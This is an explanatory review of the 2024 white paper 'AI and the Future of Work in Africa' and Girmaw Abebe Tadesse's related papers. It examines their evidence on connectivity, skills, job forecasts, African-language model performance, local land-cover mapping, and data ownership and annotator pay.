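# Girmaw Abebe Tadesse's co-authored papers on the state and ethics of AI in Africa

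## Who wrote the papers and how they were made

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a computer scientist at Microsoft who applies artificial intelligence to health, farming and the environment, much of it in Africa. He is one of more than seventy co-authors of *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, a white paper (a document that reviews a subject and recommends policy) by O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues (2024). It covers the possible effects on African economies and jobs of generative AI, which is trained on large collections of data to produce text, images, sound or other content, and discusses who should build the AI that Africans use. Tadesse also co-wrote several smaller papers on maternal health, land-cover mapping and the making of datasets, which touch on the same questions through particular technical problems.

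### Tadesse's research

Tadesse earned his doctorate at Queen Mary University of London with a 2018 thesis on recognising people's activities in video from cameras they wear. He then worked at the University of Oxford, collaborating with hospitals in China and Vietnam on deep learning to help diagnose disease. He next moved to IBM Research Africa, where he studied systematic deviations in data and machine-learning models, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Girmaw Abebe Tadesse*.

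A systematic deviation is a part of a dataset that departs from the general pattern much more than expected. Tadesse explained the idea in an invited talk at a machine-learning conference in Kigali, which AIhub's *#ICLR2023 invited talks* (2023) summarizes. Researchers first define what is normal, then search for the subgroup whose records differ from it most. Depending on the problem, the baseline may be the average of the whole dataset, the control group's outcome in a study of a medical treatment, or, in a study of attacks on an AI model, data from inputs that the researchers trust to be clean. The search has to be automatic because the number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 subgroups, because each attribute can be set to yes, set to no, or left open.

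One of his examples was child mortality. Average rates in national health surveys had fallen a good deal over two decades, but his team found groups that departed from the averages, for reasons that differed by country. The key factor was access to health facilities in Burkina Faso and region in Nigeria. In the white paper's chapter on jobs, O'Neill and colleagues similarly object that general forecasts of AI's effect on employment hide differences by gender, education, age and location.

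Tadesse now works at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, which develops AI for problems in agriculture, health care and biodiversity. Microsoft listed him as Principal Research Science Manager in August 2026. He leads the lab's Africa team, according to his biography on the *Speakers* page of the Centring Data in African AI conference website. The lab is separate from Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi, whose director, Jacki O'Neill, is the first author of the white paper.

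### The Nairobi workshop

The white paper grew out of a one-day workshop in Nairobi on 3 November 2023. An organising committee of eight people ran it:

- Jacki O'Neill of Microsoft Research Africa and Winnie Karanu of Microsoft Philanthropies
- Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Lelapa AI, a South African company
- Wesley Rosslyn-Smith of the University of Pretoria
- Barbara Glover of AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union Development Agency
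- Anne Makena of the University of Oxford
- Matthew Grollnek of the Mastercard Foundation
- Charity Wayua, for whom the white paper gives no clear affiliation

The Kenyan news outlet HapaKenya reported in *Africa is urged to collaborate to enhance AI readiness for transformative growth* (2023) that the attendees were technology experts, academics, policymakers, young people and representatives of the public and private sectors. O'Neill told them that investment in AI promised substantial returns in many sectors. But Njeri Mwagiru, a futurist at Stellenbosch Business School and one of three keynote speakers, expected growth mainly in the areas that receive investment and attention, and she warned of unintended effects.

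After the keynotes, the participants discussed four topics, which became the four main chapters of the white paper. The project's website, Microsoft Research's *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, lists the questions they started from. On macroeconomics, they asked how generative AI will affect growth, trade and development. On jobs and skills, they asked how it will change the demand for labour and the quality of work. They also asked two design questions: how to build AI that gives workers more control over their work, and how to develop it to suit the cultures, needs and values of African workers and communities. Design questions tend to lead to recommendations, and the later chapters contain more advice than evidence.

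O'Neill and colleagues chose generative AI over AI in general because people can use it by typing or speaking ordinary language. They hope this will bring computing to people who own only a mobile phone or never work at a desk. They contrast it with "traditional AI, which relies on explicit programming", but this overstates the difference, because software that sorts satellite images into farmland and forest also learns from examples, though it generates no new content. Most of Tadesse's own work is of this non-generative kind, so a result from one of his mapping papers does not automatically apply to chatbots.

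Most of the workers discussed in the white paper belong to the informal sector, which covers work and businesses outside formal registration, contracts and social protection. In cities, these are typically street vendors, taxi drivers, hairdressers and repair shops. The paper gives the sector's size as about 75 percent of employment in the chapter on macroeconomics, 85.8 percent in the chapter on workers, and both 80 percent and nine in ten in the introduction. The figures come from different bodies, including the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, but all of them describe a large majority.

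Data annotators are another group of workers who help make AI. They label or rate material so that developers can train AI models on it. An annotator might trace the edges of fields on a satellite photograph or judge which of two chatbot answers is better. In Kenya, annotators formed the Data Labelers Association in response to poor working conditions, and Centring Data in African AI listed the association as a speaker alongside Tadesse.

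### What a workshop paper can establish

Microsoft published the white paper in June 2024, seven months after the workshop, and a copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv that November. The paper's language-model examples concern GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced, so its remarks on what AI can do in African languages describe AI as it was then.

The contributors combined their own judgement with a review of published work. They used forecasts from the consultancy McKinsey and the International Monetary Fund for the economy, connectivity statistics and tests of language models for workers, and mostly the literature of AI ethics for the chapter on African-built AI. This is a reasonable way to gather scattered evidence and learn which problems worry well-informed people from several professions. Some of the evidence is also first-hand, since colleagues of O'Neill's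 at Microsoft had studied how small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria use generative AI.

The white paper contains no questionnaire, no count of the people who attended and no account of how the organisers chose them. Readers therefore cannot use it to estimate what share of African firms use generative AI, or what share of African workers fear it. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that, although they had seen small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria adopt the tools, the extent of their use across the continent was "not yet clear".

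The papers are less careful when they report opinions. The chapter "African Workers' Perspectives on Generative AI" draws on no sample of African workers. It states, for instance, that African workers want help with the mundane parts of their jobs, but cites no source. The claim is plausible, and some contributors had done fieldwork that it may be based on, but as printed it is a judgement about workers by people who were mostly researchers, officials and managers.

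*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey rather than a workshop to address some of the same questions of capacity and governance. The team came from universities in Ghana, Namibia, Rwanda and Kenya. Survey results depend on who answers, but a later team can check the numbers by asking again, which isn't possible with a workshop.

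The white paper's referencing is also uneven. In the chapter on Africa-centric AI, three consecutive footnotes cite the same article on digital financial inclusion, though the sentences they support are about the treatment of data workers in Kenya, the shortage of African languages in language models, and how developers collect training data. This looks like an editing slip. Other chapters cite better sources for the first two points, including *Time* magazine's investigation of Kenyan workers' pay and a benchmark study of language models on African languages.

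Microsoft published the white paper, and although only two of the project's eight organisers worked for the company, nine of the fourteen researchers on its staff page, also titled *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, are Microsoft employees. The company sells generative AI and gains from optimism about it, but the white paper does not read as advertising. Its contributors warn of growing dependence on technology firms in the Global North and of exploitative conditions in data annotation, both of which concern Microsoft's own industry.

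### Who wrote which part

O'Neill and colleagues call the white paper "a collective output from a wide number of people". A different group wrote each of the four topic chapters, but the paper does not list the members of any group. Several people appear twice in the author list at the end, which suggests haste.

Tadesse is fifth on that list, which is not in alphabetical order. The first ten names are the eight members of the organising committee plus Tadesse and Akua Gyekye, Microsoft's government affairs director for Africa. Microsoft Research also counts both among the project's researchers. Tadesse therefore probably did more than attend, but the white paper does not list him on the committee, and his share of the work is not publicly described. Microsoft's publication page for the *White Paper on AI and the Future of Work in Africa* opens with five names, his being the fifth, and an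 "et al.", so a hurried reader could think he was one of five principal authors.

Two details link Tadesse to the chapter on Africa-centric AI, but they don't show that he wrote it. The white paper uses the term for AI designed, built, tested and deployed around African contexts, starting from the choice of problem. The chapter's examples come largely from farming and health care, where he has worked for years, and one footnote cites a paper of which he is the first author. But Charity Wayua, of the organising committee, is a co-author of that paper, and any contributor could have cited it. Oddly, the footnote supports a sentence about African women losing jobs to automation, while the cited paper is about maternal and newborn health. The views in the chapter, as in the rest of the white paper, belong to the group.

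### The smaller papers

Tadesse's role in most of the other papers is clearer. *Bridging the gap*, the paper in the footnote, is a 2024 perspective article in *npj Women's Health* that he wrote with Ogallo, Cintas and colleagues. It sets out ways for health specialists and machine-learning researchers to work together on maternal, newborn and child health, including in countries where data are scarce or poorly organised.

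Three further papers use images from above, and all appear in his entry in a computer-science bibliography, dblp's *Girmaw Abebe*:

- *Enhancing Food Security With High-Quality Land-Use and Land-Cover Maps* (2025), with Tadesse as first author, makes the case for mapping land with a model built for the locality instead of a global one.
- *Weak Labeling for Cropland Mapping in Africa* (2024), which Gilles Quentin Hacheme led, addresses the shortage of annotated data by training on labels that are cheap to obtain but imprecise.
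- *Analyzing Decades-Long Environmental Changes in Namibia* (2024), again with Tadesse as first author, applies deep learning to archival aerial photographs.

Two more papers concern data in general. Tadesse was second author of *Advances, challenges and opportunities in creating data for trustworthy AI* (2022), by Weixin Liang and colleagues. He was also one of the 38 authors on *DMLR: Data-Centric Machine Learning Research* (2024), which ML Anthology lists under *Tadesse, Girmaw Abebe*. Data-centric research tries to improve AI systems by improving their data, whereas most research changes the model. Neither title mentions Africa, but both papers are relevant to the white paper's criticism that developers train models on the wrong data for African users.

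The white paper is his main publication of this kind. dblp, which lists his work up to January 2026, has no other Africa-wide survey of AI and no other position paper on it. The closest in geographical reach is a 2020 paper that uses AI to study mortality, linking several household surveys to predict newborn deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. dblp covers computer science and omits the article in *npj Women's Health*, so a piece in a medical or policy journal could also be missing from it.

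## What the papers report about infrastructure, skills and jobs

Using generative AI at work requires a device, an internet connection, some awareness of the tools and the skill to get useful results from them. O'Neill and colleagues expect the technology to help most where people already have all of these, chiefly in clerical, design and other desk work. They give good figures for phones and data prices, but almost none for computing power or research.

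### Phones, data prices and electricity

Most of the access figures in *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In 2021 the GSMA counted 450 million people worldwide without mobile broadband coverage, 47 percent of them (about 212 million) in sub-Saharan Africa. A year later it estimated that 348 million people in Africa had no internet-enabled phone, so more people lacked a suitable phone than lacked coverage. According to World Bank figures in The Chronicle, a Zimbabwean newspaper, 3G networks covered 84 percent of the population in the average sub-Saharan country at the end of 2021, but only 22 percent of people used mobile internet.

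Price explains part of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues note that Africans outside North Africa pay disproportionately high prices for mobile data, and that five of the ten most expensive countries are African. According to Health Policy Watch's *Digital tools can transform maternal and child health*, a gigabyte cost nearly 6 percent of monthly income on average in 2024, more than three times what the United Nations considers affordable. That year 40 percent of Africans were online, but only 28 percent of those in rural areas. Since slightly more than half of Africans live in rural areas, these rates imply that a little over half of city dwellers were online.

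Shared connections could reach some of the others. The white paper mentions public hotspots and village polytechnics in Kenya, and cyber cafés in towns and rural centres across the continent. Trust is a further problem for small firms. Many tools have free versions, but owners tend to keep confidential business data out of them because they do not know whether the developers will train future models on it.

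The white paper gives much less detail on electricity and computing power. O'Neill and colleagues list unreliable power, computing capacity, cost and a lack of investor confidence as obstacles for African countries, but they do not say how many homes or firms have a steady supply of electricity or how much computing African researchers can use. Their only electricity figure is that Kenya gets more than 90 percent of its energy from renewable sources, which they think could make the continent a good place for large computing centres. But renewable power can still be unreliable, and Kenya is not representative of Africa, since South Africa, for example, generates most of its electricity from coal.

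### Schooling, skills and research

The white paper's schooling figures come from a 2018 article in *Africa Renewal*, a United Nations magazine. Only 30 to 50 percent of children of secondary-school age attend school, and 7 to 23 percent of young people are in tertiary education. Rates are lowest in Central and Eastern Africa and highest in the south and north.

Only half of African countries have computer skills in the school curriculum, compared with 85 percent of countries worldwide. The comparison comes from *Africa's future is bright—and digital*, a World Bank blog post by Salah-Eddine Kandri of the International Finance Corporation, the bank's private-sector arm. The white paper dates the post to March 2024, but Kandri wrote it "as we turn to a new decade", so it is probably from about 2020. The figure is a share of countries, not pupils, and a school can have computer skills in its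 curriculum but no computers.

African countries score between 1.8 and 5 on the Digital Skills Gap Index, below the world average of 6. O'Neill and colleagues took these scores from a 2022 publication by the Boston Consulting Group. The World Bank's *Digital Skills to Accelerate Human Capital for Youth in Africa* cites the same publication. It adds that 12 of the 20 countries with the weakest digital skills are African and that only 11 percent of the continent's tertiary graduates have formal digital training.

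All of this concerns fairly basic skills. O'Neill and colleagues also want a smaller group, such as business leaders and policymakers, who know enough to influence how AI systems develop, and a still smaller group of experts who can build them. They write that underfunded research and a lack of postgraduate places limit expert training in many countries. They give no figures for budgets, places or graduates, only a footnote to an article in *Nature* about African postdoctoral researchers. The claim is believable, but it needed better evidence because their hopes for African-built AI depend on these experts.

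### What people in universities report

In a survey published in December 2025, Aryee and colleagues asked students and staff in five countries about AI education. They recruited through university networks and received 156 online responses, of which 57.8 percent came from Ghana, 17.5 percent from Rwanda, 15.6 percent from Namibia, 5.2 percent from Kenya and 3.9 percent from Zambia. Only about eight people responded from Kenya and six from Zambia, so the survey is mainly informative about Ghana. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents were men, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. The team also wanted to learn about cooperation between universities and industry, but a sample from university networks is a poor guide to what employers want.

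The respondents expected AI to matter but had little practice with it. On a scale from 0 to 4, students averaged above 2.5 when asked whether AI would shape their field within five to ten years. They averaged 1.43 for involvement in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities, where 1 means "occasionally".

About half of all respondents named money as a barrier, and more than a third named unreliable or expensive internet. Nearly half did not know of available programmes or forums, and 69 percent were unsure whether their country had a national AI strategy. When Aryee and colleagues asked what would make AI education more effective, 76 percent chose industry partnerships and internships, 69 percent better computing and laboratory facilities, and 68 percent scholarships or other financial aid.

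The survey's findings broadly match the white paper's on cost, internet connections and computing facilities. The survey probably understates the connection problem, because everyone who answered could fill in an online form. It also found that many people never hear of existing training, which the white paper mentions only briefly and which could be addressed by advertising courses, at much lower cost than building a computing centre.

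According to the abstract of Aryee and colleagues' paper, most respondents who rated the AI content of their courses as very relevant felt well prepared for jobs. But in the body of the paper, only 28 percent of that group agreed that they were prepared, while 41 percent were neutral and 22 percent disagreed. Even if the remaining 9 percent all strongly agreed, only 37 percent would have felt prepared. Among those who called their courses somewhat relevant, 23 percent agreed. A difference of five percentage points in such a small sample is weak evidence for the "clear link" that Aryee and colleagues see between relevant courses and confidence about work.

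The survey is also less independent of the white paper than it looks. Tadesse did not co-author the survey, but Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded it, and the institute is part of the AI for Good Lab, where he works.

### The shortage of jobs and the growth estimates

O'Neill and colleagues write that 10 to 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year, while only 3 million formal jobs are available. They cite no source, but the same numbers appear in the African Development Bank's *Jobs for Youth in Africa* (2016), whose endnotes give the sources. The 10 to 12 million comes from a 2012 report, *African Economic Outlook*. The 3 million is a projection for 2010 to 2020 that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in 2013, and it covers only sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison therefore seems to be between entrants from the whole continent and jobs in only part of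 it, and neither number is a recent count.

The figures are still in use. In May 2026 Martin Fregene, an official at the bank, gave them as 11 million and 3 million, according to The New Times' *AfDB bets on agriculture to absorb Africa's 11m annual job seekers*. There is surely a large shortage of formal jobs, but figures that have barely changed since before generative AI existed cannot show how AI is affecting employment. Not everyone without a formal job is unemployed. According to the bank's strategy, about a sixth of young people who were not studying were in wage employment and another sixth were outside the labour force. The remaining two-thirds were unemployed, had given up looking for work, or had insecure work such as self-employment or a job in a family business.

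The white paper's growth estimates are weaker. They come from a 2023 report in which McKinsey suggested that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year to labour productivity until 2040. Compounded from 2024, this would raise output per worker by about 1.6 to 10 percent by 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt the tools and how workers use the time they save. O'Neill and colleagues do not adjust the range for African conditions, but they warn that poor infrastructure and the cost of the tools could reduce the gains.

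They also write that in South Africa generative AI "could account for 0.5% of the GDP growth due to automation". This could mean half a percentage point of growth each year, which would be substantial, or 0.5% of total growth, which would be negligible.

Some of the evidence on how AI will affect different sectors is about older technology. The white paper predicts the largest productivity gains in manufacturing, transport and routine work, citing a 2019 briefing for the European Parliament on AI in general. Elsewhere it predicts that generative AI will affect desk work first. Its figure for the share of workers employed in farming also varies, from about 60 percent in the introduction to half in the chapter on macroeconomics.

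O'Neill and colleagues give figures for the informal share of employment that range from about 75 to 90 percent, which leaves about 10 to 25 percent of workers in formal jobs. The difference matters because they expect generative AI to spread first in formal and semi-formal work. The group they expect it to affect first could be two and a half times as large if the informal share is 75 percent rather than 90 percent.

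### How soon AI will affect African workers

The white paper's main dispute is with an IMF study, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how many jobs are "exposed" to AI. The study scored each occupation by how far the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. A country's exposure is the share of its workers in high-scoring occupations. This share was about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. Manual work scores low, so countries with many farmers look less exposed.

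AI may either help or replace workers whose jobs are exposed to it. To estimate which was more likely, Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF used a second index, based on the skills a job requires and its social, ethical and physical setting. They thought that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could suffer and the rest could benefit. They also found that college-educated workers are more exposed but better placed to gain. O'Neill and colleagues do not distinguish exposure from harm when they summarize the research as showing that highly skilled workers are "particularly at risk".

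The IMF team expected AI to cause less immediate disruption in poorer countries. But these countries are also less ready to use it, so they may miss the early gains and fall further behind.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that the disruption could be greater than such forecasts predict. Earlier kinds of AI required a business to employ someone who knew machine learning, whereas anyone with a suitable phone and some mobile data can use a chatbot. They report that small and even micro businesses already use ChatGPT, AI-assisted search and image generators. They expect small businesses in big cities to adopt the tools while rural ones go without.

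They also object that the IMF's approach leaves out which jobs people want. A study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that young people in ten African countries preferred secure work, such as public-sector jobs, and were least attracted to medium-skilled jobs in farming and manufacturing. Clerical and professional jobs may be few, but losing them would close off the careers many graduates hope for. This objection holds even if the IMF's percentages are right.

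In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere and the size of each sector stays fixed, and that they left out trade and other links between countries. The omission could matter a good deal for Africans who do digital work for foreign clients. If a company in London replaces an outsourced service with software, someone in Nairobi can lose work even though no Kenyan firm has adopted AI. O'Neill and colleagues describe digital work as part of a global labour market elsewhere in the white paper, but they do not use the point here.

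Later evidence partly supports both views. The 2024 access figures fit the white paper's expectation that the change will reach cities first, since rural people are much less likely to be online. They also fit the IMF's doubts about readiness, because even a free chatbot is expensive to use for someone who spends 6 percent of a month's income on a gigabyte of data. The low involvement in AI coursework that Aryee and colleagues found in 2025 suggests slow preparation, but a person can use a chatbot every day without taking a course. None of these figures measures jobs that AI has created or destroyed. A direct test of the timing would compare hiring for clerical and other exposed jobs in cities like Nairobi and Lagos before and after local firms adopted AI tools.

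The two views are more compatible than the white paper suggests. O'Neill and colleagues themselves expect generative AI to have limited use for now in farming, construction and small-scale manufacturing, which is much of the reason the IMF's figure is low. A country with low average exposure can still see early disruption among office workers in its capital.

### Women's jobs and the maternal-health paper

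O'Neill and colleagues single out women as a group that could lose work to automation, because women hold most of the low-skilled and repetitive jobs. They cite *Bridging the gap* for this, the maternal-health article by Tadesse, Ogallo and colleagues, whose abstract doesn't mention employment or automation.

The evidence on related points is better. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that women are more exposed to AI than men but also better placed to benefit from it, though this pattern across many countries may not hold for a market trader in Lagos. A World Bank paper, *Analyzing the gender digital skills divide in SSA*, found that women and girls in sub-Saharan Africa face especially large gaps in access to internet-enabled devices and advanced technical training. This supports a different worry, that women will be unable to use AI at all.

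*Bridging the gap* is more useful as a proposal about skills. Tadesse, Ogallo and colleagues argue that health specialists often rely on their own expertise and make too little use of machine learning, while computing researchers build complex models without enough knowledge of health care. They illustrate the cooperation they propose with five applications from their own projects:

- checking the quality of health data automatically, so that analysts know its limits
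- combining data that different organisations hold separately
- finding groups of patients for whom a treatment or programme works better or worse than average
- tracking how patterns in the data change over time
- helping health specialists understand how an opaque "black box" model reaches its results

The search for groups with unusual outcomes is similar to the work on child mortality that Tadesse presented in Kigali. It requires statistical software and good survey data, but not a chatbot, and it gives better tools to people who already have a profession. This is a more modest and probably quicker way to build AI capacity than training a new generation of AI researchers.

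Case studies by the team that ran the projects can show that this kind of cooperation is workable, but not how many deaths it would prevent. The wider literature is also small. The scoping review *Data science and artificial intelligence for maternal, newborn and child health* began with 11,320 records and ended with 52 articles on work in Africa.

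## Whether Africa should adapt foreign-built AI or build its own

O'Neill and colleagues trace the weaknesses of foreign-built AI models to their training data, little of which is in African languages. They say OpenAI declared only four in the training data for GPT-3: Swahili, Afrikaans, Kinyarwanda and Igbo. English made up 93 percent of that data, according to *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). Much of what models learn about Africa also comes from outsiders, such as development agencies and foreign universities, while many African sources exist only on paper or in speech.

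Models make more mistakes on subjects that are rare in their training data, so O'Neill and colleagues expect them to do worse in African workplaces. They cite early research with small and medium businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, in which generative AI failed at some writing, image, voice and transcription tasks, but they give no failure rates. They also repeat the complaint that the models are "really Americanized".

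Several teams have since tested the part of this argument about language, but the part about outsiders is harder to test. A chatbot could fail a Nairobi shopkeeper because its training data included too little about Kenya or because foreigners wrote what was included, and more data would fix only the first problem.

### The three options

The white paper discusses whether Africans should add their data to existing models from the Global North or train Africa-centric ones on the continent. The first option would cost Africans less, because foreign companies have already paid for the computing and the engineers. Chatbot users would get the improvement in the next version. But the company would decide which languages to include, what to charge, and whether to credit or pay the people who supplied the data. O'Neill and colleagues note that artists and authors are suing developers for using their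 work without permission, and that African contributors have little reason to volunteer theirs.

The main argument for separate African models is control. Their developers could choose the problem, set the terms for using the data and write payment into the project from the start. They could also build small models for cheap phones, which large companies have less reason to do. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, written for Lelapa AI, the company of one of the white paper's organisers, Shikwambane (2026) similarly calls for efficient language models. The obstacles are shortages of computing power and experts, and the small amount of text in most African languages. The white paper has no cost estimate for any option.

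It mentions a middle option in a single sentence, which proposes African models that act as "auxiliaries of existing base models". A base model is a general-purpose model that others can train further for a particular use. An African team could take a published base model, train it further on African text and keep the result. This would avoid most of the cost of training, but the team would inherit the base model's faults and depend on its developer for the next version.

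None of the three options guarantees payment for data, because African and American companies alike can either copy websites without paying the writers or buy data under a fair contract.

### How well models handle African languages

The white paper's most encouraging evidence is about GPT-4, which O'Neill and colleagues say outperformed "traditional multilingual models" on messages in Swahili, English and Sheng, a Nairobi youth slang, without fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task). They cite a study by Ochieng and colleagues, co-written by O'Neill, that used 3,719 WhatsApp messages from two health groups for young people living with HIV. Seven models labelled each message as positive, negative or neutral and explained their answers.

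All seven were large language models like GPT-4, so this comparison doesn't support the claim about traditional models. Mistral-7b, a small model from a French company, got the highest overall score, with GPT-4 close behind. Overall scores are a poor guide here because 94 percent of the messages were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have looked accurate. GPT-4 was better at finding the 137 negative messages, which the team wanted to flag for the groups' medical facilitator, and its explanations showed a better grasp of Swahili and Sheng. All seven models struggled with cultural nuance.

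Later tests are more informative, though they too predate the strongest models of late 2026. Yu, Alabi and colleagues (2025), in *INJONGO*, asked native speakers of 16 African languages to write requests about banking, travel, home and dining. GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, identified what the speaker wanted 70.6 percent of the time, against about 81 percent in English. Smaller fine-tuned models did better than GPT-4o in the African languages. The team also found that sentences reflecting African culture were more useful than Western-centric ones for transferring skills from English. This is some of the best support for the white paper's point about outsiders, though it comes from a narrow task.

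Differences among African languages are also large. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists one Claude model at 96.7 percent for Hindi, 89.5 percent for Swahili and 78.9 percent for Yoruba on a knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages. The weakest model listed is at 64.7 percent for Swahili and 46.1 percent for Yoruba, so people who can only afford a cheaper model may lose more by using their own language. Anthropic's first system card (the document it publishes with a new model) to report the gap between English and low-resource languages was the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 2026.

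The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model scored higher in English than in the African languages on average, and translation was the hardest task. But Google's Gemini 2.0 identified a text's topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Swahili, which has the most data of the 14 languages, consistently scored highest among them. This fits the white paper's explanation, although languages with more data also differ in other ways, such as how many researchers work on them.

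### Adapting a base model

Outsiders can retrain only open models, which their developers have published, and these used to be much weaker than closed models in African languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 17 African languages, and the best open model reached 63 percent of GPT-4o's performance.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, tried the middle option by continuing to train open models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba on about 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of this was text in 20 African languages, and the rest included computer code, mathematics and machine translations. They then averaged the models' scores out of 100 on seven tasks, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension.

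With extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B rose from 40.3 to 63.6, passing Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is almost twice as large and scored 60.7 without extra training. Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B started well ahead of Qwen, at 54.8, but improved only to 58.8. Yu and colleagues conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than how many languages it already covers. That favours adapting a model over training one from nothing, because general ability is expensive to build and foreign developers have already paid for it. Training on African text alone slightly lowered Gemma 3 12B's scores in arithmetic and general knowledge, which recovered when the team added code and mathematics.

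Training lowered Qwen's English score from 83.4 to 79.9 and required up to 64 Nvidia H100 processors. The models are not finished chatbots because the team did not train them to follow instructions, and little African-language data exists for that training.

The gains hardly spread to languages outside the training data. In another experiment with a smaller model, the average score for five such languages, including Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, stayed at about 32. It rose to 48.6 after the team added text in 30 more languages, including those five, and scores for the original 20 languages did not fall. Each language therefore seems to need its own data. Even 50 languages are a small share of the continent's total, which the white paper puts at "well over 1,000" in one place and over 3,000 in another.

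AfriqueLLM is better evidence for the quality of adapted models than for African control of them. Its authors list Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and universities and institutes in Canada and Germany as their affiliations, but no African institution. Microsoft also gave computing credits, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced the machine translations, and much of the African-language text came from existing collections of web pages. But the team has published the models, so African developers can use and change them.

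### Tadesse's comparison of local and global maps

Tadesse's own evidence for local models comes from *Local vs. Global* (Tadesse, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), which mapped cropland, trees, buildings and other types of land in Murang'a, a farming county in Kenya. The paper compared its map with three worldwide maps, from Google, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the mapping company Esri.

They trained two models. The first, the "teacher", learned from commercial satellite images with pixels about 33 centimetres wide, which covered only about half the county. Experts had outlined 11,382 examples of land types, mostly on these images. The second model, the "student", learned from the teacher's output, the experts' outlines and data from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. It needs only free satellite images with 10-metre pixels, so it could map the whole county. Commercial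 images of the county would cost about $45,000 at the lowest list price the team quotes.

The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a map misses a type of land or shows it in the wrong place.

| Map | F1, seven land types | F1, separate crop test | F1, separate built-up test | Cropland shown (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 336 |
| ESA | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 431 |
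| Esri | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1,020 |
| Local model | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1,291 |

The score for seven land types overstates how well the local model performs, because the test included examples from its training. The two separate tests are fairer because they used new outlines, and the local model's lead over Esri was larger in both. But the team's experts drew these outlines too, so the model may have learned their way of deciding what counts as a crop.

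Tadesse and colleagues also report intersection over union, which is less reliable here. It can't be higher than F1 when both are calculated on the same pixels, yet they report 0.46 for the local model and an F1 of 0.43. They may have calculated the two on different pixels.

A county official planning food supplies would find almost four times as much cropland on the local map as on Google's. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few labels, did not check the map on the ground, and did not account for the seasons, although a field can look like bare soil before planting. They also studied only one county in one year. The study provides good evidence for using local training data in Murang'a, but little evidence about chatbots.

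The map is not a purely African product either. Six of the ten authors worked at Microsoft and three at the Kenya Space Agency, which chose the county. The teacher model started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. "Local" here means trained for a particular place, so the project is closer to the white paper's middle option than to building AI independently.

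### Who controls the data

Collecting more African data could improve models and still harm the people who supply it. The risk is data extraction, which means taking data or data work from a community without fair control, credit or payment. O'Neill and colleagues compare it to Africa's long history of exporting raw materials. In *African Data Ethics*, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) found the same worry in many of the 50 documents they reviewed. According to their sources, African contributions to data science mostly benefit companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Chinasa T. Okolo co-authored both papers, so they are not fully independent.

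Oral and indigenous knowledge is a particularly difficult case. If nobody records it, models will have little information about the communities that hold it. Recording it could create paid work and improve voice tools, which many people prefer to typing. But a community that releases its recordings openly has little control over how companies later use them.

In the white paper, O'Neill and colleagues suggest a possible answer from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand whose model aims to give indigenous communities control over their own data. This is a form of data sovereignty, a community's or country's control over how others collect, store and use data about it. They also mention computer scientist Jaron Lanier's proposal to recognize the people whose data trains AI. They admit that nobody knows whether such schemes will spread, and they don't explain how an African version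 would work.

*DMLR* (Oala, Maskey and colleagues, 2023), a paper on data-centric machine learning that Tadesse co-signed, makes the more specific recommendation to consider data trusts, which set legal rules for who may use a dataset and how. Its examples are traffic data in Delhi, shared data in the European Union and health data in Switzerland. It mentions Africa only through a talk by Dina Machuve about farm data in East Africa.

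Oala and colleagues also illustrate how little credit people get for data work. By October 2023, the American researchers who collected the handwriting samples behind MNIST, a famous dataset, had fewer than 150 citations for that work, while a paper by other researchers that people often cite instead of the dataset had 60,000. If well-placed scientists get so little recognition, villagers who record stories or translate sentences are unlikely to get more without a contract.

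Community control of data could also make AI harder to develop. The AfriqueLLM team could gather text in 20 languages because others had already made it freely available. If every community set its own conditions, a developer would have to negotiate with each of them, and small African firms might find this harder than Google would. A trust covering many communities could reduce the work, but its members would have to agree on terms. Community collection is possible, though. *Awal* (2025) describes a project that gathers translations and transcribed speech in Tamazight, a North African language also known as Berber, for training AI.

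### Annotators and the Fairwork principles

Data extraction also includes the labour of annotators. O'Neill and colleagues describe this work as poorly paid and often exploitative, with too little protection from psychological harm. They cite *Time* magazine's report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. In the chapter on Africa-centric AI, however, the footnote for the claim about these workers' treatment is one of those that mistakenly cite an article on digital finance.

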